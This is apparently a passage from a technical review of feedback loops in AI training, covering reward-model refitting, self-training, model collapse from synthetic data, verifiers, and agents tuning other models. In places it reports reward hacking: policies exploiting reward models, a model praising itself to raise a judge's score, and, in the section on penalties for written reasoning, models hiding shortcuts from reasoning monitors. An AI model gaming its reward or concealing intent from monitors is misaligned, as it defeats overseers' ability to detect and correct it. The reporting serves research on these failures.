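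Policies that continued from the previous round's weights had to undo earlier overoptimization and lost most of the benefit of refitting. With sampled data, their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting the policy each round avoids this but discards the previous round's policy training. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design.

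*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) refitted the reward model more often. The policy had 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model simulated the human choices. One version retrained both the policy and the learned reward model from their original weights after every 25,600 choices, using all the data so far. This resembles the best design in the four-round study, and it beat collecting all the choices from the starting policy. Another version updated both models after every 64 choices.

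With earlier continuous methods, performance improved for a while and then dropped sharply. These methods train on a signal for each answer, equal to the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus ½. Asghari and colleagues prevented the drop by adding a small positive constant to every signal. For example, if one answer has a predicted probability of 0.6 of beating the other and the constant is 0.02, the signals are +0.12 for the better answer and −0.08 for the other, so training reinforces good answers more than it suppresses bad ones. A lower learning rate delayed the drop but gave worse results.

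The best version also selected pairs on which an ensemble of reward estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the non-iterative method's performance with 200,000. The widely quoted thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a million choices. The fixed simulator provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so these results show that frequent refitting can be stable when a fixed reference is available, but not how it performs with inconsistent human raters.

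### Refitting without fresh judgements

Some methods need less labelling because existing models supply the new information. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 35-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps in clinical counselling or creative writing. When they trained it on the original reward model alone, its scores on outside benchmarks showed the familiar rise and fall. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

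They then built about 15,000 new training pairs for the counselling reward model. Each paired a high-scoring reply that showed none of the known bad habits with one that showed at least one of them. Adding these pairs to roughly 30,000 original examples barely changed the reward model's test accuracy, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined, mostly because of different bad habits.

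This does not contradict the four-round study, because psychologists did not judge the new pairs. The old reward model's scores and another model's judgements determined which replies were labelled as preferred. The experiment also refitted the reward model only once. It does show that a reward model can be accurate on old test answers and still have weaknesses that a policy will exploit.

Their alternative keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties to the reward. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for recurring faults in those the reward model scores highly, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The system drops penalties that recent answers no longer trigger.

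| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak score and reduced the decline, but scores still fell slightly by step 200. The method can act on a habit only after it has appeared in several answers. In counselling, the most common habits persisted at low rates, so the list tended to grow.

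Other proposals couple the two models more tightly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step on the policy's own answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. It also describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. Such updates keep the reward model current with the policy's answers, but its scores can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two models may converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

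### When repeated retraining converges

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition for retraining to converge when a model's predictions change the data it is next trained on. For instance, a traffic forecast changes which roads drivers choose. Let θ(t) be the parameters deployed at step t and D(θ) the data distribution that results from deploying θ. Each retraining chooses θ(t+1) to minimize the average loss on D(θ(t)).

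Their condition uses three constants:

- ε limits how much deployment changes the data. If two models differ by some distance, their data distributions differ by at most ε times that distance.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, which must be strongly convex.

Suppose two deployed models are a distance m apart. Their data then differ by at most εm, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεm. Because the curvature of the loss is at least γ, the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)m apart. If ε < γ/β, each retraining brings any two models closer, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point.

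For a numerical example, let the model predict one number θ with squared error, and let the data have mean 1 + εθ. Here β and γ are both 1, and retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t).

With ε = 0.5, θ settles at 2. With ε = 0.9, it settles at 10, which is ten times the mean the data would have without feedback. Starting from zero, it takes 44 rounds to get within 1% of that value. With ε = 1.1, it diverges, passing 1,100 by round 50. The stable points are self-consistent because each model fits the data it produced, but the theorem does not guarantee that those data are desirable.

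Training on the data from all rounds slows the divergence but does not stop it. With ε = 1.1, θ reaches only about 5.6 after 50 rounds. Fixed outside data can stop the divergence. If 20% of every training set is outside data that always has mean 1, the feedback factor falls from 1.1 to 0.88 and θ settles at about 8.3.

These results apply to reward models only by analogy, because neural network losses are not strongly convex. A policy that trains longer between refits moves farther in response to a given change in reward, which corresponds to a larger ε. Refitting often, with short bursts of policy training in between, therefore resembles changing a controller in small, checked steps.

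Human labels also weaken the feedback. The policy determines which answers raters see, but a good rater's verdict on a given answer does not depend on the policy. A reward model flexible enough to match those verdicts everywhere would therefore have the same best fit whatever answers it trained on. This no longer holds when the model being trained also supplies the verdicts, because the verdict on a given answer can then change with the policy.

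### Rewards from the model's own answers

Majority voting is a simple way to create such rewards. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Suppose each question has only one plausible wrong answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, the most common answer will usually be correct, and training moves its accuracy toward 100%. At 40%, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and training moves its accuracy toward zero.

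With 60 easier questions and 40 harder ones, accuracy rises from 52% to 60%. The reward is agreement with the vote, and its average rises from 60% to 100%. Accuracy improves because the model becomes more consistent, and it stops improving once the model always gives its majority answer.

A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so it can also reach full agreement in worse ways, such as giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training on mathematics quickly rivalled training with known correct answers. With further training, the same reward could favour confident wrong answers.

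R-Zero, introduced in 2025, adds a model that writes the questions. This questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match the majority answer, and a penalty discourages near-duplicate questions. The solver then trains on questions near that level of agreement, using the majority answers as labels. These questions are challenging, but they are also the ones on which the vote is least decisive.

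In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. They tested saved copies on 500 held-out mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
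| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy rose 1.4 points from round 2 to round 4, then fell 14 points by round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once also fell, so it had not simply become more consistent at problems it could already solve. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined under every self-training method tested. R-Zero also trains repeatedly on its own outputs (covered in the next section), so these runs cannot separate the effect of wrong rewards from the effect of narrowing data.

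Common warning signs, including the variety of the generated text and the variance of the rewards, did not reveal the decline, but a measure of novelty did better. After each round, Wang and colleagues fitted a small language model to the training text and tested how much harder the next round's text was to predict. In the R-Zero run, this difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six runs, stopping training once the difference had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% without the rule. The rule prevents the decline by ending training, so it does not make the loop itself stable.

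### Judges that held up longer

Stronger judges may postpone the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking when policies trained against judges that scored answers without reasoning first. When the judges reasoned before scoring, scores from a separate gold-standard judge also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The gold-standard judge was itself a language model, so the higher scores could reflect better answers or answers that mislead both judges.

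Partial checks against facts can also help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, with another model judging the predictions. The trained model learned to raise its score by praising itself. To counter this, the developers based part of the reward on fixed correctness checks, which the judge's biases cannot affect. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues similarly find that improvement is strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when models assess themselves.

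### A penalty on written reasoning

Rewards can also change text they do not score. Baldo and colleagues found that patterns in their policy's answers spread to the reasoning it wrote before answering, which was not given to the reward model. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, grew from 1% to 59%. This matters because developers read such reasoning to detect reward hacking.

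Applying a reward to a model's reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized signs of reward hacking in a model's reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intent while it continued to hack (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had damaged the measurement that developers would use to judge whether it was working, because counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement.

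## Training each model on the outputs of the last

A model's outputs can influence later training as data, as well as through a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that grew over several generations of the company's models. The models kept using words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" in metaphors, although users had not asked for them.

### How the goblins spread

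In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so its responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

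OpenAI then compared answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. The words also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions as in answers produced with them. OpenAI also found many uses of the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the example answers that the model learns to imitate. The models had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

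OpenAI attributes the rise in creature words to a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained creature words. The model then used those words more often, some of its answers entered the fine-tuning data, and training on those answers made the words even more common.

OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's higher scores for responses containing the words, the parallel rise and the words' presence in the fine-tuning data. It inferred that the habit spread from Nerdy to other responses and that recycled answers contributed. Such a spread could explain the parallel rise, but so could another cause acting on all responses. OpenAI does not describe a training run that left out only the generated answers, so nobody knows how much of the growth came from recycled data. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but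 this mainly removed the responses where the words were concentrated.

Corrections in this loop arrive a model generation late. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause of the creature words, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data, but it still had to instruct GPT-5.5 not to use them in the coding tool Codex.

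Filtering words out of a model's outputs may not stop the next model from learning the tendency behind them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the same preference, even after the data was filtered, provided both models had started from the same base model.

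### The simplest closed loop

Repeated training on generated data can cause drift even without a reward. A simple example is a model that is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance v. In each generation, the current model produces n samples. The next model takes the mean and variance of those samples, and the old data are discarded.

The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the new variance is slightly too small on average:

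expected v(t+1) = (1 − 1/n) v(t).

With a sample size of n = 100, less than 1% of the original variance remains after 500 generations. Larger samples slow the loss in proportion, so with n = 10,000 the same loss takes about 50,000 generations.

The mean also moves at random, because each sample average differs slightly from the mean of the model that produced it. On average, the squared distance between the current and original means grows by exactly as much as the variance shrinks.

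Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance removes the downward bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage rises and falls compound to a loss. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical run retains about 0.6% of its variance after 500 generations. About 6% of runs end with more variance than they started with, and these keep the average across runs at its original level.

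Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that with unbiased estimates the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance grows because the means wander, not because the variance vanishes. Rare runs with very large variances dominate the expected distance, whereas in a typical run the mean stops moving as the variance shrinks. Since developers usually train one sequence of models, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and *Context Collapse* (2026) argue for judging loops by what happens in almost every run instead of by averages.

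Original data stabilize this loop. If 10 of every 100 samples come from the original distribution, with variance 1, and one ignores the difference between the two means, the variance settles where

v = 0.99 (0.1 + 0.9v),

which gives about 0.91. Including the difference between the means raises the figure to about 0.95. The original samples also pull the mean back, because each generation keeps only 90% of the previous error.

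### Drift without a restoring force

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) extends this analysis to exponential families, a large class of models that includes normal distributions, Poisson distributions and coin flips. Fitting such a model requires only certain averages of the data, such as the fraction of heads. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the model's averages equal to those in the data. The expected averages of the next generation therefore equal the current ones, so the averages follow a martingale, a random process with no tendency to drift up or down.

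If the averages are bounded, such a process must eventually settle, and only at a point where sampling adds no more noise. For example, a model of a coin might start at 60% heads, then repeatedly generate M flips and adopt the observed fraction of heads as its new probability. It eventually produces only heads or only tails, with a 60% chance of ending at only heads. Nothing in the data corrects errors along the way, much as when a plant's inputs lack persistent excitation.

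Jangjoo and colleagues found that adding a single outside data point per generation can prevent collapse, even when the model generates an enormous number of its own. Generating more points weakens the outside point's corrective effect, but it weakens the random drift to the same extent.

Preventing collapse does not make the model accurate, however. With one outside flip of a fair coin per generation, their formula for the long-run distribution implies that the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With m outside flips per generation, the typical error is 1/(2√(2m + 1)). Reducing it to about 0.05 takes 50 outside flips per generation, and generating more flips from the model does not help.

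A prior pulls the parameters toward preferred values, much as leakage does, and can also prevent collapse in some models. A normal prior prevented it in a simple model of interacting magnets, but with an exponential prior on the mean of a Poisson distribution, the mean still went to zero unless there were outside data. These results assume large samples and far fewer parameters than data points, which is not the case for most neural networks.

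The share of outside data can even shrink toward zero over time without leaving a permanent error, if it shrinks slowly enough, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) note in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. In their simplest model, each generation mixes the previous model with the true distribution, which gets weight α(t), so each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(t). If α(t) = 1/t from the second generation on, the error after t generations is 1/t of the original, so it approaches zero. If α(t) = 1/t², the error never falls below half of the original. This calculation ignores sampling noise.

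### A stability condition for mixed data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, derived a condition for more general models. Each generation trains on a fixed set of real data plus λ synthetic examples for every real one. If both sources are unlimited, the best model that the architecture can express is a fixed point. Models that start close enough to it converge to it if

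λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best available model, α is the smallest curvature of the training objective at that model, and L is an upper bound on how much the curvature varies between examples. If the best model matches the real data exactly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so less than a third of the training set can be synthetic.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The normal distribution above, with 10% original data, has λ = 9 and is still stable. The proof resembles the one for repeated retraining in the previous section, but it assumes curvature only near the best model instead of everywhere. With finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that the model probably stays near the fixed point, at a distance that depends on the sampling error.

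Experiments tested the idea by repeatedly fine-tuning image generators. One diffusion model remained stable on small photographs of objects for every λ up to 1. The same type of model was stable on faces only for λ below about 0.5. Every model trained only on synthetic images diverged.

### Sampling temperature

The martingale result assumes that a model's outputs follow its learned probabilities exactly, but developers often adjust the temperature T, a setting that makes outputs more or less random. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A model that has learned probabilities of 60% and 40% for two outputs produces them 69% and 31% of the time at T = 0.5, and 55% and 45% at T = 2.

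Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, used dynamical-systems theory to work out what happens when such outputs return to training. They assume a finite set of possible outputs and a model that can match the frequencies in its data closely. The data accumulate, so when the dataset has k entries, a new output changes the frequencies by about 1/k. The long-run behaviour then follows

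θ′ = τ(θ) − θ,

where θ is the vector of learned probabilities and τ is the effect of the temperature. Time in this equation runs with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

At T = 1, τ(θ) equals θ, so the only source of drift is noise. Because the steps shrink as 1/k, the total drift is finite, and a larger initial dataset makes it smaller. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable system, which any small systematic error can destabilize. When T is below 1, a few outputs come to dominate. When T is above 1, each output either nearly disappears or becomes about as common as the others that remain. In both cases, the information in the original data is eventually lost.

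The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, and convergence can be extremely slow. When two outputs are near an even split and T = 0.9, the dataset must grow 512-fold for a small imbalance to double, compared with twofold at T = 0.5.

The degeneration still occurs when a limited amount of outside data is added at each step, although the theorem does not give the exact amount that would prevent it. With two possible outputs and outside data split evenly between them, the even split is stable if the share of outside data exceeds 1 − T, which is 10% at T = 0.9 and 50% at T = 0.5.

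### Replacing or accumulating data

In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it continue each passage of the training text. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text. They produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

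The continuations came from beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling at random. It favours common outputs, as a low temperature does, so it may have caused some of the narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues did not separate this effect from ordinary sampling error.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Test loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data, including the originals. This held at temperatures 1.0 and 0.3. The low-temperature result does not contradict Marchi's theorem, because the experiment covered only a few generations.

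When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a growing, purely synthetic dataset, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone did not explain the difference. Linear regression gives the same ranking. The table shows the expected error relative to a model trained once on real data.

| Data used | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
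| Latest outputs, constant amount | 10 | 100 |
| Latest outputs, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all outputs | 1.5 | 1.6 |

With accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded, though it does not shrink.

Accumulation was less successful with image models. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, still got slowly worse on photographs of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. Under replacement, it got worse much faster and eventually produced essentially the same face every time.

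### What counts as collapse

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

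| Work | What counts as collapse | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare outputs disappear; later, the model barely resembles the original | Repeated training on generated data |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Test error grows without limit | With replacement, but not with accumulation |
| Bertrand and colleagues | The model shrinks to a single output | Training only on generated data |
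| Marchi and colleagues | Outputs become uniform or reduce to a few | Any temperature other than 1, without enough outside data |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | The fitted averages stop varying between samples | Maximum likelihood without outside data |

A model can lose its rare outputs while its average test error stays bounded, because rare cases contribute little to an average. Bounded error is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept them. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting all earlier data, which they do not do. They still regard the loss of rare outputs as a real threat.

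Whether a model trained on synthetic data collapses depends largely on the source of that data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's outputs. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generates the data receives only stable data. Collapse spreads from source models that lack this stable input. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that repeated training on generated data can settle on a structured dataset, but it analyzes only networks without nonlinear units.

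Ignoring its own past outputs can stop a model from learning. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyses a game in which a generator must eventually produce only new, valid sentences of an unknown language. An opponent supplies examples but may also return the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones. If the generator ignores every sentence it has already produced, the opponent can keep returning those sentences and reveal nothing new. Restricting the generator's outputs at the start solves this when the number of examples needed is the same for every possible language. Under weaker requirements, some tasks that are possible without returned outputs become impossible with them. The game does not require varied outputs, so a generator that succeeds could still lose rare ones.

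### How a verifier changes the loop

Developers usually filter a model's outputs before training on them, using tests, human raters or other models. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how filtering changes the step from one generation to the next. It studies linear regression with a verifier that accepts an example only if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction.

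Without the verifier, retraining on unlimited samples returns the same parameters, so nothing corrects old errors and noise can accumulate. With the verifier, the map from one generation's parameters to the next is a contraction, which means it brings any two starting points closer together. Its fixed point is the centre of the verifier's beliefs, whether or not that centre is correct.

For example, suppose the true answer is 0 and the verifier's estimate of it is 0.1. The model's answers vary around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts those within 2 of its own estimate. The model's next estimate is the average of the accepted answers. If the model starts at −0.4, the verifier rejects more low answers than high ones, so one round moves the model's estimate to −0.28. After six rounds, it is within 0.003 of the true answer. It then moves past the true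 answer and settles at the verifier's estimate of 0.1.

With a stricter verifier, which accepts only answers within 1 of its belief, the estimate still converges to 0.1, but faster. It reaches −0.04 after one round and 0.06 after two.

Yi and colleagues prove that successive models converge to the verifier's centre if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. If that number stays constant, their bound includes some permanent sampling error. They define collapse as a long-run error higher than that of the first model, which was trained on real data. By that definition, a verifier can prevent collapse if its bias is small, but can cause it if its bias is large.

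In their experiments, quality improved early and then plateaued. An image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its outputs. Its best error score was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without verification, the images degraded severely. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued earlier or declined.

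The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so the generator was recovering information that the verifier already had. The filter in a test on news summaries with a 135-million-parameter language model also used outside information, because it compared each generated summary with a human-written one. Filtered training improved the summaries before levelling off, while unfiltered training left the score fluctuating around its starting point for 15 rounds. R-Zero, described in the previous section, had no such outside reference, so its labels could drift along with the model.

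### Selecting for preference

A filter can also select what people like instead of what is correct. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on selected outputs moves the model toward the outputs with the highest reward and eliminates the variation in reward.

Even a mild preference is enough. Suppose a model produces two kinds of answer equally often. Users see two random answers at a time, and when the kinds differ, they choose the first kind 60% of the time. The next model trains on the chosen answers. If p is the share of the first kind, each round changes it to

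p + 0.2p(1 − p).

The first kind's share rises from 50% to 89% after ten rounds and passes 99% after 22, even though 40% of choices between the two kinds still favour the second. A reward that scores creature words slightly higher could have the same effect if the higher-scoring answers were repeatedly used as training data.

Adding original data to each training set limits this effect but does not restore the original balance. If 10% of each set is original data, split evenly between the two kinds, the share settles at 79%. If half is original data, it settles at 55%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) notes more generally that the original distribution is not a fixed point when users select the synthetic data. It also shows that people who deliberately choose bad outputs can push the model away from what genuine users prefer.

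All these results treat the preference as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies loops in which a model's outputs also change the preferences that users apply when selecting outputs. It also cites work on several models that train on one another's outputs, in which links between the models can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of selection.

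## AI agents that tune and fine-tune other models

The filters in the previous section select which outputs the next model trains on. AI agents similarly select among whole training runs. An agent changes the data, code or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), trains a model, and keeps or discards the change based on the model's score.

### Searching for a better training script

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses this program to compare agents with older search algorithms. Each trial trained a model for five minutes on one GPU, and each method ran three separate searches, each with 24 hours of training time. The score was validation loss in bits per byte, where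 lower is better, and every search began at about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
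| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE and CMA-ES are classical algorithms. TPE estimates which settings tend to score well, and CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution whose centre, width and shape it adjusts after each result. Centaur runs CMA-ES with help from a language model. On 30% of trials, the language model sees the distribution and can replace the proposed settings.

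Ferreira and colleagues found that language models had trouble keeping track of the search. Two other methods gave Qwen3.5-27B the full history of trials, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, about the same share as in random search. CMA-ES stores what it has learned in a few numbers, whereas an agent has to work it out again from a growing text. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also reports that CMA-ES did slightly better on average on continuous settings. Both comparisons date from March 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models.

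### Ten hours of post-training

The fine-tuning run in the first section came from PostTrainBench, which pairs four base models with seven tests and sets a ten-hour limit for each pair. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had fine-tuned. Adding a few worked examples to the base models' prompts, without further training, raised their average to 18.1%.

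*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports higher scores from November for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version. On function calling, which tests whether a model can write correct commands for software tools, the agent scored 93.5%, against 84% for the official version. The agents have an advantage in this comparison because they train a separate model for each test, while an official model has to handle all of them.

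Repeated runs of the same agent can end very differently. In the March results, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some runs must have gone well while others hardly improved the model. Extra time helped only some agents. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often quit before the tenth hour.

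GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium reasoning effort but 17.2% at high. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning filled the agent's context window, so the program had to compress its record of the run more often. Newer systems store that record outside the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes one such system, DataMaster, which organizes its data-preparation attempts as a tree and saves reusable findings in a shared memory.

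### Drift by selection

Every score contains some noise, so an agent that keeps the highest scorer also selects for luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best scorer will look about 1.6 points better than it is. With 10 candidates the error is about 0.8 points, so a hundred times as many trials only doubles it.

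If the candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 1,000 scores about 2.3 points above average, and half of that is real. When true quality varies by 0.1 points, the winner still scores 1.65 points above average, but only 0.06 points of that are real. Luck therefore accounts for a larger share of the lead as an agent uses up the large improvements and starts choosing among small ones.

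If the agent keeps the old score of its current best model rather than rescoring it, a lucky result becomes the bar for every later change. After 1,000 equally good candidates, the agent will typically have kept six or seven changes that add nothing, and the bar will be 1.6 points too high. A change that truly adds 0.5 points then passes only about 1% of the time, compared with 84% against an accurate bar. The search appears to have converged even though useful changes remain.

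Scoring the current model afresh before each comparison corrects the score that a proposed change must beat, but it lets harmful changes through. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so a change that lowers true quality by 0.1 points passes 44% of the time. If every proposal were that harmful, 100 proposals would lower true quality by about 4.4 points. A comparison with the original model would reveal this decline, but no single comparison between a model and its proposed replacement would.

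The agent can also require a minimum gain before accepting a change, like the dead zone in adaptive control. With a margin of 1.4 points, it accepts the harmful change 2% of the time, but it accepts a change that truly adds 0.5 points only 10% of the time, down from 76%. Population-based training, covered earlier, also selects its copies by noisy scores.

### When reusing a validation set matters

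Noise comes partly from the randomness of training and partly from the limited number of test questions. Training a candidate several times averages out the noise from training, but does not remove the noise from the test questions if every copy answers the same ones.

In the autoresearch experiments, the strongest methods improved the score by 0.014 to 0.017, and luck seems to explain little of that. An agent using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters averaged 369 trials per search, and its best score was still 0.9910. Unless nearly all its edits were harmful, the noise was too small to produce much apparent improvement.

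Chance could still determine the ranking of methods with similar scores. The Opus agent and TPE differed by 0.0002, while the standard deviation between searches was 0.0027 for the agent and 0.0019 for TPE. The best and worst CMA-ES searches ended at 0.9741 and 0.9829, a wider gap than separates most of the methods in the table.

Post-training is more exposed because its tests are short. In the run from the first section, the agent compared models on 150 programming problems. Near a score of 37%, the standard error is about 4 points. If ten equally good versions had independent errors, the highest scorer would look about 6 points better than it is, on average. The whole test has only 164 problems, so the agent chose between versions using most of the questions that determined its final score, though it did not train on them.

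Reuse usually does less harm than that calculation suggests, because related models tend to fail on the same questions. If two equally good versions disagree on 20 of the 150 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 points if their errors were independent.

How much information the tuner receives also matters. Of the data-weighting tuners described earlier, the one by Engstrom and colleagues showed signs of overfitting to its few target samples, while the one by Driss and colleagues also helped on held-out questions.

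If an agent learns only whether each change passed, there is a limit to how much noise can inflate its final model's score. After 100 decisions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, each leading to at most one final model. With noise of 0.5 points, the best-scoring of that many models would look at most 5.9 points too good on average. Ordinary searches should stay well below this limit, since reaching it would require changes designed to exploit the noise. The limit does not apply to an agent that reads which questions failed and writes training data to match them, because it gets far more information from each test.

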